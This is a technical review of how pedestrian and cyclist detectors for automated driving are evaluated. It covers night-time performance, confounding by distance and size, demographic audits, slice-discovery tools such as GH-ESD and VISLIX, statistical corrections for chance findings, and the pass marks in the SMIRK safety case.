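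The much larger reported gain, from 28.7 to 72.4, is for images from a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. Brown and colleagues attribute it to class weighting on the full thermal dataset, but all four scores for the weighted detector are identical to those of their final thermal model. For that model, they had also reduced the number of classes and filtered the images, which cut the number of cars from 73,623 to 31,615 in training and from 7,133 to 1,107 in validation. The scores before and after weighting are therefore not directly comparable, and the share of the gain due to weighting is unknown.

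The 580 cyclists need a closer look because Brown and colleagues combined KITTI's "cyclist" class with BDD100K's "bike" class and put BDD100K's riders among the pedestrians. Braun and colleagues' estimate for KITTI implies that only about a tenth of the "cyclist" boxes in the merged training data are whole cyclists. Most of the others mark only a bicycle, ridden or parked. A parked bicycle is background in a KITTI image but a "cyclist" in one from BDD100K, so the detector trains on conflicting labels.

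A fair test of class weighting would keep the images, classes and validation set fixed, change only the weights, repeat the training several times and report cyclist AP and false alarms separately.

### Cyclists at night

KITTI and Tsinghua-Daimler have no night images. Caesar and colleagues report scores for bicycles and for night scenes in nuScenes, but not for bicycles at night. Braun and colleagues report rider scores on EuroCity Persons only for daytime and compare day with night only for pedestrians. Li and colleagues labelled the lighting in PAVE but did not split their detection scores by it. The Waymo Open Dataset includes night scenes, but none of the studies discussed here reports a score for its cyclists at night.

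BDD100K is the exception. In the day-to-night studies that use it, detectors scored much lower at night on riders and bicycles than on pedestrians and cars. Cui and colleagues do not give daytime scores for these classes, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to darkness.

On nuScenes, two camera detectors had 55% and 58% lower mAP at night than on the whole validation set. PointPillars is a useful control because it uses only lidar, which does not depend on street lighting, yet its mAP was also 36% lower at night. Night scenes contained few objects, and annotators had more trouble labelling them. If these differences affected all three detectors equally, darkness itself would account for a drop of only about 30% to 34% in the camera scores. This rough estimate covers all classes together.

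EuroCity Persons has few examples that combine two uncommon properties, being a rider and appearing at night. Of its 238,285 labelled people, 8.3% are riders and 15.5% appear at night. If the two properties were independent, 1.3% of the people, or about 3,060, would be riders at night. The dataset has 1,564, about half as many. Pedestrians per image are slightly more numerous at night than by day (5.0 against 4.6), but riders per image fall from 0.45 to 0.22. Since "riders" include people on motorbikes and scooters, there are fewer than 1,564 cyclists at night.

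The same calculation for nuScenes, where 11.6% of frames are from night scenes, gives between 1,160 and 1,620 bicycle boxes at night. The true number is probably lower, because night scenes have fewer objects. Each 20-second scene has about 40 labelled frames, so these boxes could come from as few as 30 to 40 bicycles, some of them parked.

EuroCity Persons could support a useful estimate of recall for riders at night. Its test set contains about 30% of the data, which works out to roughly 470 riders at night. Many of these are different people, because the researchers kept only one frame every four seconds. If all 470 were independent, a recall of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 55%. Excluding small and heavily hidden riders would widen that interval.

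Adding the night gap to the cyclist gap does not reliably estimate a missing score for cyclists at night, partly because darkness can have "the same effect" on pedestrian and cyclist detection in different senses. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians by day, 80% of pedestrians at night and 80% of cyclists by day. If darkness lowers recall by 10 percentage points for both groups, the detector finds 70% of cyclists at night. But darkness also doubles the pedestrian miss rate, from 10% to 20%. If it doubles the cyclist miss rate too, from 20% to 40%, the detector finds only 60% of cyclists at night.

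The real effect could be larger or smaller than either estimate. A dark, thin bicycle frame may disappear against an unlit road sooner than a person's body does, but reflectors can make a cyclist easier to detect, as they did in Haensel and Bertram's tests.

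## Pedestrian audits: separating darkness from distance, size and age

A gap between day and night results does not prove that darkness is the cause, because people in night images may also be farther away or partly hidden more often than people in daytime images. DarkDriving avoided this problem with its paired images. With ordinary driving data, evaluators have to control for these differences afterwards, using whatever annotators recorded about each person. Most of this work concerns pedestrians, and the studies below give no separate results for cyclists.

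### A gap that mostly disappears

Suppose a detector is tested on a hypothetical set of 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, and the night pedestrians are farther away on average.

| Distance | Found by day | Found at night | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 720 of 800 (90%) | 258 of 300 (86%) | 4 points |
| 30 m or more | 120 of 200 (60%) | 378 of 700 (54%) | 6 points |
| All | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 636 of 1,000 (63.6%) | 20.4 points |

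The raw gap is 20 points, but at equal distances it is only 4 to 6. To get one adjusted figure, the evaluator weights the gap in each distance band by the share of night pedestrians in that band:

adjusted gap = Σ s(d) × (day recall(d) − night recall(d)) = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4 points

The remaining 15 points come from distance. Weighting by the daytime shares instead would give 4.4 points, so an evaluator should state which weights the figure uses.

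The bands are also crude. If the distant pedestrians average 40 metres away by day and 70 metres at night, distance still explains some of the 6-point gap. Narrower bands would help, but each would contain fewer people, and every added property splits the groups further. Five properties with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, most of them nearly empty. Researchers therefore usually fit a statistical model to compare many properties at once.

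### What predicts a missed pedestrian

Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, analysed which factors affect the performance of six detectors on nuScenes. FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR use cameras, while Megvii, PointPillars and TransFusion-L use lidar. A detection counted as correct if it had the right class and its centre was within 2 metres of the labelled one. The camera detectors found 52% to 57% of pedestrians, and the lidar detectors found 63% to 85%.

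For each pedestrian, the researchers recorded distance, speed, direction, size, angular size (how large the person appears from the car), how much of the person was hidden, and whether the person was moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. For each scene, they recorded the district, month, time of day, rain, and eleven readings from the nearest weather station, including solar radiation.

The researchers first examined one property at a time using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently detection improves or worsens as a property increases. Tau can miss a relationship that reverses, as when a detector finds people easily from the front and back but not from the side, so they also calculated mutual information. This measures how much knowing a property reduces uncertainty about whether the detector will miss the person.

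To examine the properties together, the researchers trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict misses from all the recorded properties. They then used Shapley values to divide the credit for each prediction among the properties. Suppose the forest predicts a 40% chance of a miss for an average pedestrian and 60% for a distant one in the dark. Adding distance first raises the prediction from 40% to 55%, and darkness adds the last 5 points. Adding darkness first raises it to 50%, and distance adds the last 10. Averaging the two orders gives distance 12.5 points of credit and darkness 7.5. The researchers ranked each property by the average size of its credits over all pedestrians.

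Distance, angular size and occlusion ranked highest for all three camera detectors. Angular size, occlusion, speed and whether the person was moving mattered most for Megvii and TransFusion-L. The lidar detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. For PointPillars, movement, speed and occlusion looked important when considered one at a time but ranked low in the forest, where the length of the person's box ranked first.

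Lighting was one of the less influential factors for the camera detectors. Time of day affected the lidar detectors somewhat more, and it strongly influenced false detections by Megvii and TransFusion-L. Because lidar supplies its own light, time of day is probably a proxy for something else that differed between the scenes, such as how crowded they were. PointPillars' lower score in nuScenes night scenes is consistent with this explanation.

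Darkness may still impair cameras despite its low rank. These measures summarize all pedestrians, so a condition that affects few of them ranks low even if its effect is large. Suppose darkness doubles the miss rate from 30% to 60%. If half the pedestrians appear at night, Kendall's tau between darkness and misses has a magnitude of 0.30. If only 5% do, the magnitude falls to 0.14, even though the miss rate in the dark is still 60%.

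The evidence on lighting was also limited, because the test data came from only 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. If night scenes are as common there as in nuScenes as a whole, about 17 of the 150 were at night. Everybody in a scene shares its time of day but not the same distance, so the data contain fewer independent examples of lighting than of distance. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that their rankings are not causal, because several models can predict misses equally well and still rank the properties differently.

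Adding more properties to such a model can make its estimate of the effect of darkness worse. Distance is a confounder, since darkness does not change how far people are from the car. But darkness often makes a person's outline fainter, so comparing only people with equally sharp outlines removes part of the effect of darkness.

Faint outlines strongly predict detection failure. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written with Volkswagen, used synthetic and real images to examine 21 possible influences on six camera detectors, and classified 16 of them as limiting performance. The most severe effects came from occlusion, the strength of the edges around the person, the proportions of the bounding box, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The 16 also included time of day and the brightness of the person's own pixels.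 A statistical model that included all of these factors would divide the effect of darkness among several of them, and could attribute very little of it to time of day.

### An audit by age, sex and skin tone

Evaluators face the same problem when they group pedestrians by age, sex or skin tone. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested the 24 best methods on a pedestrian benchmark of the time and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. Of the studies discussed here, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) is the largest to test newer detectors by age, sex and skin tone together. It covers eight detectors, four that detect many kinds of objects (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four designed for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet).

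The researchers used 8,311 images from BDD100K, EuroCity Persons and CityPersons, a daytime dataset. Two annotators judged age and sex from each person's appearance, and a third person helped settle disagreements. This produced 20,115 age labels, only 591 of them for children, and 16,070 sex labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from an earlier study of BDD100K. The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall, with little or nothing blocking them from view.

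The paper's main claims changed between versions. The first preprint, from August 2023, was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The table shows the difference in miss rate, in percentage points, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Comparison | First preprint | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children missed more than adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Women missed more than men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
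| Dark-skinned people missed more than light-skinned people | 7.52 | 0.44 |
| Children missed more than adults, by day | 22.05 | 22.45 |
| Children missed more than adults, at night | 26.63 | 25.48 |

The age gap remained, but the skin-tone gap almost disappeared. *Bias behind the Wheel*, the journal version of the study by Li and colleagues, concluded that detection was balanced overall between light-skinned and dark-skinned people. It appeared in the 2025 programme of FSE, a software engineering conference.

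Nearly all of the original skin-tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned people, and their gaps were 31 and 28 points. The average gap for the other six was 0.2 points. In the journal version, YOLOX missed between 2% and 5% of dark-skinned people at each of three levels of image contrast. Between the two versions, the results for children changed for all four general detectors but stayed the same to two decimal places for the four pedestrian detectors. This suggests the researchers changed how they ran the general detectors, rather than the images or labels.

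By then the original claim had spread. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* put the gap at just over 7.5% and attributed it to training images that show more light-skinned people. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reported that the problem was worse in low light. The claim rested on two unusual results, which the average over eight detectors had concealed.

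### Children and women at night

The pedestrian detectors show the effect of low light most clearly, because their age results appear not to have changed. The table shows their miss rates, in per cent, from the first preprint.

| Detector | Adults by day | Children by day | Adults at night | Children at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 26.6 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 83.1 |
| CSP | 28.7 | 47.1 | 63.4 | 76.1 |
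| MGAN | 27.9 | 43.7 | 49.7 | 69.0 |
| PRNet | 34.8 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 93.0 |

All four missed most of the children at night. But they also missed far more adults than in daylight, so the average age gap was slightly smaller at night (17.6 points) than by day (19.8). The wider gap at night in the eight-detector average therefore seems to come from the general detectors. The published percentages suggest that the night figures cover only 71 children. If those children are independent samples, the 95% interval for ALFNet's miss rate on them is 73% to 90%, which is too wide to show whether darkness affects children more than adults.

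Part of the day–night difference may also reflect how familiar the detectors were with each dataset. The developers of all four pedestrian detectors had tested them on the CityPersons benchmark, which supplied 233 of the 520 children seen by day. At least 68 of the 71 children seen at night came from a different dataset, EuroCity Persons.

In the first preprint, the detection gap between men and women was close to zero by day and 3.5 points at night. The night gap was still significant in the journal version. Height alone is unlikely to explain this, because women are shorter on average by day too. Clothing or distance from the car could contribute.

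### Size, image quality and uncertain labels

Detectors may miss children more often than adults because children are smaller. Li and colleagues offer this explanation and show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes. This is consistent with size causing the age gap, but it does not show how much of the gap would remain between children and adults who appear the same size in the image.

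Their robustness check does not resolve that question either. They randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults from the test set, kept all the children, and found that the age gap remained. Discarding adults at random changes a detector's miss rate for them only by chance, so the gap was unlikely to disappear. Choosing adults whose boxes matched the children's in height would have been more informative.

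In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) compared detection across body poses using 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. They found that detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, with straight arms or with their legs parallel. To check whether size explained these gaps, they repeated the analysis on people at least 110 pixels tall. This control is useful but incomplete, because it still groups people 110 pixels tall with people 400 pixels tall.

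In a sample that large, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions in a way that does not depend on sample size:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

In the first preprint of the age, sex and skin-tone audit, h is about 0.41 for the age gap and 0.03 for the sex gap. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

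Labels can also be unreliable, especially for skin tone. Li and colleagues reused labels from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). In that study, even the same annotator sometimes labelled small images of pedestrians inconsistently. Wilson and colleagues therefore kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, which corresponds to a person roughly 160 pixels tall, and required two of three annotators to agree.

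Wilson and colleagues found that average precision was 4 to 10 points higher for light-skinned people, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the difference. But their validation set contained only 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people. They estimated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. Their result is hard to compare with the near-zero gap in the later audit because the studies used different detectors and measures.

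### Finding a cause and reporting a risk

A detection gap still puts people at risk even when it can be explained. A child whom the software misses because of her size is in the same danger as one it misses for any other reason. Brandao warns that unequal detection could lead to unequal accident outcomes. Whether it does also depends on the rest of the vehicle, but the size explanation gives no reason to expect that children are safe.

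Both arguments can be right because they apply to different questions. An engineer looking for a fault to repair needs the adjusted gap. In the invented example, entirely removing the effect of darkness would raise night recall from 63.6% to only 69%. Raising night recall beyond 30 metres from 54% to 75% would bring overall night recall to 78%. The team should therefore work on distant pedestrians first, even though this first looked like a lighting problem. Li and colleagues suggest brightening images to reduce unequal detection, but this may do little for children if size is the main cause. In the DarkDriving tests, brightening often made detection worse.

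Anyone deciding whether a car can operate at night needs the unadjusted miss rate, because pedestrians on real roads are not matched by distance. The test set must then contain the mix of distances that the car will encounter. If half of the night pedestrians on its routes are within 30 metres, the same detector finds 70% of them rather than 63.6%.

The choice of what to match matters as much when comparing children with adults. A 1.2-metre child at 30 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at about 42 metres. Comparing these two pedestrians shows whether the detector has trouble with children for reasons other than their size. For braking, the relevant comparison is with an adult at 30 metres, because the car has the same distance in which to stop.

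A risk report also has to include people whom annotators cannot classify. Wilson and colleagues had 4,979 sufficiently large pedestrian boxes from BDD100K's training set, but annotators agreed on a skin tone for only 3,513. Poor light can keep annotators from judging skin tone, so leaving out the other 29% probably removes some of the people who are hardest to see. An evaluator can keep them as an "unknown" group and report its miss rate alongside the others.

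## Software that searches for failing slices

The pedestrian audits began with a list of properties, such as age and distance, and compared the detector's results across them. This method finds failures only in groups that somebody thought to test. To find the slice that mattered in Tempe, a tester would have had to think of a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk. Safety teams choose some slices in advance because they matter regardless of the scores, but nobody can list every combination of clothing, posture, lighting and background. Slice discovery automatically searches for subsets of the data on which a model fails unusually often.

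### From clusters to descriptions

Early tools such as SliceFinder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) searched tables with columns such as age or region. Images have no such columns, so Spotlight and Domino, both from 2022, used embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar images get similar numbers. Spotlight takes embeddings from the model under test and looks for clusters with many errors. Domino takes them from CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a caption fits an image, and also produces a description of each cluster.

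Most later tools represent each example by an embedding or a set of attributes, group the errors, describe what the members of each group have in common, and then check that the model does worse on examples that fit the description. A team needs the description to collect more examples of the same kind.

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues tested Domino and Spotlight on a classifier meant to recognize a person in about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The classifier often failed when the person wore a hat. Domino's top group contained 64% of all the errors, and one of its descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight's top group had an error rate of 92% but no description. The researchers looked at samples from both groups and found it hard to tell how they differed from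 the other photographs. They were comparing these tools with their own method, but an engineer clearly would not learn from a label like "vocalist" that the classifier had trouble with hats.

### Searching attributes chosen in advance

Gannamaneni and colleagues start from attributes that a safety expert might use to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. For pedestrians, the method has four steps:

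1. The software cuts each labelled pedestrian out of the image, and CLIP chooses between "young" and "adult", "male" and "female", "dark" and "white" skin, dark and bright clothing, and blurry and sharp. For BDD100K, occlusion comes from the dataset's own labels. The software also sorts pedestrians into ten size groups.
2. People check 60 examples of each CLIP label to estimate how often it is right.
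3. SliceLine calculates the detector's miss rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranks these slices.
4. The software repeats the search with miss rates corrected for wrong labels, then merges the two rankings.

SliceLine's ranking balances the miss rate against the size of the slice:

score = 0.95 × (e_S − e)/e − 0.05 × (N − n)/n

Here e_S is the miss rate in the slice, e the overall miss rate, n the number of pedestrians in the slice and N the total number. With an overall miss rate of 5.7% among about 2,240 pedestrians, a slice of 319 pedestrians with a miss rate of 22% scores 2.4, while a slice of 22 with the same miss rate scores −2.3.

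The correction is needed because wrong labels mix the groups and make them look more alike. If a is the miss rate among pedestrians who have a label, b the rate among those who do not, and p and q the shares of those two groups that CLIP sorted correctly, the corrected rate is

e_S = (a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Suppose a detector misses 30% of people in dark clothing and 10% of everyone else. If CLIP's labels are correct for 80% of the people it labels "dark" and 90% of the others, the measured miss rates are 26% and 12%. The formula recovers the true 30%.

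The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is doubtful when a person is in deep shadow, since the shadow may cause errors in both. In the celebrity photographs, where human labels gave the true error rates, the correction usually improved the estimate but could overshoot. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, the uncorrected estimate was 38% and the corrected estimate was 61%. For people in hats without beards, the true rate was 51%, the uncorrected estimate was 33% and the corrected estimate was 69%.

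The table shows the five worst slices for a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
| Sharp, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
| Sharp, adult | 466 | 14.7% |
| Sharp | 773 | 12.6% |
| Sharp, male | 582 | 12.6% |

The published figures imply that the detector missed roughly 7% of the pedestrians labelled sharp and 5% of the others. It would be odd for a detector to have more trouble with sharp pedestrians than with blurred ones, and the labels were often wrong. When people checked them, "sharp" was right only 48% of the time and "blurry" 71%. The correction for these errors divides the 2-point difference by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1, or 0.19, which gives about 11 points. With only 60 checks per label, the divisor has a standard error of about 0.09. Raising or lowering it by that much would make the corrected difference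 7 or 20 points, respectively.

The slice of people in dark clothing is more plausible, but it may partly be a slice of people at night. CLIP labelled only 30% of the people in bright clothing correctly and the rest as wearing dark clothes, and a bright coat can look dark in a dim image. Gannamaneni and colleagues did not include lighting in the search, although the method could have used BDD100K's time-of-day tags. They also removed small pedestrians, and therefore many distant ones, partly because CLIP could not label them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the results.

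On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the five worst slices for a model that classifies every pixel all contained people labelled as dark-skinned. The corrected miss rate for these people was 5.9%, against 1.5% overall, but the label was right only 55% of the time. Since the skin-tone gap in Li and colleagues' audit almost vanished between versions, this finding should be checked with human labels before anyone relies on it.

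### Why detection is harder to search

Spotlight and Domino were built for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector can find nine pedestrians in an image and miss the tenth. If the software marks the whole image as a failure, crowded scenes look worse than they are. A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians everywhere will miss at least one person in 5% of images with one pedestrian and in 40% of images with ten, so a search over images would report crowded streets as a failing slice. An embedding of the whole image also contains more information about the street than about the one person the detector missed.

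False alarms are even harder to analyse, because they have no labelled object whose attributes the software could look up. Gannamaneni and colleagues exclude them, since a useful description would have to cover almost anything that can appear in a street. Other tools describe whatever is inside the false detection box, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck.

### Testing hypotheses on single objects

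*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Apple, applies the search to individual objects and false boxes. It does not need a fixed list of attributes.

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions in which the detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also captions objects from the dataset, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.
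2. For each hypothesis, the vision-language model decides whether the object in a given box fits. The software converts the model's numerical preferences for "yes" and "no" into a matching score between 0 and 1: c = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)).
3. The software keeps objects with a score above 0.5, sorts them, and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors against the matching score. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

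If being partly hidden by a person causes a detector to miss bicycles, it should miss clear examples of such bicycles more often than doubtful ones. But the steepest slope among many windows can be steep by chance. For example, if a window contains five objects with scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 10, fifty times the threshold. Slopes from larger windows are less erratic. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation test, which requires a strong and statistically significant association, and it worked about as well.

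The test used about 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a face dataset. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 failure slices for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these slices and to a similar set for segmentation. The main measure was the share of a slice's ten best-matching objects that annotators had also assigned to that slice. GH-ESD averaged 73%, while HiBug2, an earlier tool that searches combinations of tags, averaged 63%. The table shows the slices most relevant to driving.

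| Failure defined by the researchers | Objects | Closest hypothesis from GH-ESD | Correct in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bicycle, ridden or pushed, seen from front or back | 335 | Bicycle partially occluded by a person | 80% |
| Missed car, partly hidden | 1,558 | Car more than 30% obscured | 80% |
| Missed person inside a car | 249 | Out-of-focus person | 90% |
| Stroller detected as a bicycle | 33 | Folding bicycle | 20% |

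The bicycle result is encouraging, because a rider does hide much of a bicycle seen from the front. In the third row, nine of the ten objects are right, but the label "out-of-focus person" is misleading. An engineer who read it would check the camera's focus, when the trouble is with people behind car windows.

None of the 21 slices concerns darkness, so the benchmark cannot show whether GH-ESD would find a failure on cyclists at night. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because the researchers replaced every error outside the chosen slices with the correct answer. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" as a hypothesis, but this replacement may have erased many of the errors that would have supported it.

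Hypotheses drawn only from the language model's general knowledge scored 62%, and those drawn only from the images scored 21%. So a person with enough time could also have thought of most of the useful hypotheses.

### Thirteen slices of a car detector

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) returns to clustering but lets people inspect and change the clusters. For each missed object or false alarm, the software combines an embedding of the box with one of a surrounding region twice its size. It then groups dense clusters of similar errors into slices. It adds correct detections that lie close to those errors to give each slice a precision and a recall. Language models write an explanation.

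Six engineers and researchers who had worked on driver assistance or automated driving tried VISLIX, and three of them used it to examine a car detector. The images came from PASCAL, a collection of general photographs, so the results do not describe a system in a car. On the validation images, the detector found 752 cars, missed 209 and produced 186 false alarms. VISLIX sorted these errors into 13 slices.

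In one slice, the detector often mistook motorcycles for cars, and its precision was only 0.12, or about seven false alarms for every correct detection. Other slices contained buses, vehicles at airports, and exhibition cars with open bonnets. The slice with the most misses showed overlapping cars on streets, and Yan and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to poor labels. For example, if an annotator draws one box around two cars, a correct detection of either car may overlap too little with that box, and the label then counts as missed. Training the detector on more street scenes wouldn't fix the labels. In the airport slice, one expert noticed real cars that the annotators had left unlabelled, so correct detections of them counted as false alarms.

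VISLIX builds each slice around errors, so precision and recall in a slice do not mean quite what they usually do. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cars in snow. If the ten missed cars look alike and only five of the detected cars are similar enough to join them in a slice, the slice has a recall of 33%, although recall across all 100 cars is 90%.

One of the experts searched the errors for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the results to include 8 misses and 5 false alarms. VISLIX reported a recall of 0.27, which implies that it added three correct detections. Even if these 11 cars (8 missed and 3 detected) were a random sample, the 95% interval for recall would run from 0.10 to 0.57. To find out whether snow is a problem, the expert would need every snowy image in the set, including those in which the detector made no mistakes.

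### Chance findings

A search that tries enough slices will find some that look bad by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices: 183 single tags, 713 pairs and 2,770 triples. If the detector performed equally well on all of them, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 183 of the 3,666. The same test would flag about five of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses.

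Small slices make this worse. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 10% in every slice, each slice contains 20 pedestrians, and the search reports any slice in which the detector misses at least six. Each slice has a 1.1% chance of being reported, so a search of 3,666 slices would report about 41 by chance alone, each with a measured miss rate of 30% or more.

The remedy is to retest the reported slices on fresh data. The table shows what happens if the team collects 100 new pedestrian examples for each reported slice and confirms the slice only if the detector misses at least 20 of them.

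| True miss rate | Chance of being reported (6 of 20 missed) | Chance of being confirmed (20 of 100 missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 58% | 99% |

Probably none of the 41 false slices would survive, while nearly all the real ones the search reported would. The new sample also gives a less biased estimate of the miss rate, since a search tends to pick slices whose measured rate is too high by chance.

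Stricter statistical tests can help when fresh data are scarce. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of slices tested. With 3,666 slices of 20 people, the detector would have to miss ten people in a slice, rather than six, for the slice to be flagged, so the search would overlook many real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank / number of tests, and accepts that finding and all those ranked before it. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their rank correlation test, and the results remained stable.

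The fresh images should come from different drives, because more frames from the same clips would add little independent evidence. Datasets contain so few cyclists at night that splitting them into a search half and a test half may leave too few in either. A clear description of the failing slice is especially useful then, because the team can use it to record more examples.

Checking a slice on new data does not correct labeling errors. The BDD100K slices contain hundreds of people each, so chance is a smaller concern than CLIP's difficulty distinguishing sharp pedestrians from blurred ones. CLIP would probably mislabel new images in the same way, which could produce the same misleading slice.

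### Whether people understand and use the slices

In the VISLIX study, experts agreed with 65% of the explanations, were neutral on 21% and disagreed with 14%. According to one explanation, the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but these objects had more likely hidden part of the dog. Two experts found the explanations superficial. An earlier human evaluation of slice discovery, which Yan and colleagues cite, found that experts' own explanations of a slice can also be inconsistent or biased.

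Agreement is weak evidence of understanding, since a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Asking the experts to predict how the detector will do on new images would be a stronger test. However, one expert did notice a dense cluster of people with horses in a person detector's results that VISLIX had not marked as a slice, and the detector's precision on that cluster was 0.32.

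Some evidence suggests that slices can help improve a detector. Yan and colleagues trained the person detector for one more round on images resembling eight slices that the experts had saved. Its mAP rose from 75.4 to between 78.5 and 78.8, depending on how they chose the images, whereas another round on the original training set lowered it to 72.7. In a slice of bicycle scenes, recall for people rose from 79% to between 85% and 87%. But they measured these gains on the same validation images in which the experts had found the slices, so they could be smaller on new images.

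Zhang and colleagues tried to improve bicycle detection on COCO by giving more weight to images with bicycles partly hidden by people. AP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle images. However, the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, so each training step changed the detector more. Repeating the ordinary training at that rate would show how much of the five-point advantage came from the extra weight on this slice.

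## Pass marks and coverage for each slice: SMIRK and RISC

A pass mark is the highest miss rate a detector may have on a slice, set in advance. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, show where such marks come from. SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. The researchers published it with its full safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, because no open example was available to study.

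### From a hazard to a test result

SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then compares the area around the detection with the training images and rejects the detection if it looks too different. If the cage accepts the detection, the car brakes at full force.

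The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers rural single-lane roads on clear days, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Night driving and cyclists are outside it. Within these limits, the safety case links each hazard to a test. The chain for a missed pedestrian has six steps:

1. **Hazard:** SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake. The team rated the severity very high but noted that the driver can still brake.
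2. **System requirement:** SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. **Detector requirement:** The detector must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision.
4. **Pass mark:** The detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
5. **Slice:** The evaluator selects the test images within that distance.
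6. **Result:** The detector missed pedestrians in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%. With the safety cage switched on, the number rose to 2,927, or 3.2%, which still passes.

The pass marks came from earlier work, not from an estimate of how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable. Borg and colleagues took a related requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from a worked example in the guidance for AMLAS, the method they used to build the safety case. They then checked this mark in their own tests. Another earlier study inspired the 7% limit.

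A separate pass mark allows at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. The detector alone failed it, with 330 false alarms in 158,066 images. The safety cage cut the false alarms to 23 but also rejected 2,762 correct detections. The hazard analysis gives some reason to accept this trade-off if the driver is watching the road, since the driver can then brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but cannot counteract needless braking.

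### Weak slices behind a passing score

Engineers who had not helped develop the detector ran the final tests with simulated people who did not appear in its training data, and split the results into slices. The table gives miss rates as a share of images that contain a pedestrian, calculated from the published counts.

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by detector | Missed with safety cage |
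|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres | 87,012 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Women | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Men | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. No slice officially failed, because the 7% limit applied only to all pedestrians within 50 metres taken together. SMIRK would have failed a 7% limit by a wide margin on pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, but that slice had no pass mark of its own.

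Without the safety cage, the detector had 165 misses within 50 metres and 165 among people partly outside the picture. These are almost certainly the same images, because someone crossing the road leaves the camera's 45-degree view only when close to the car. All the nearby misses therefore seem to come from about 1% of the nearby images. Some of these misses may be less dangerous than they look. In one image, the detector's box covered much of the visible person, so braking would still have been correct, but the IoU was only 0.3, probably because a single stray pixel had stretched the label.

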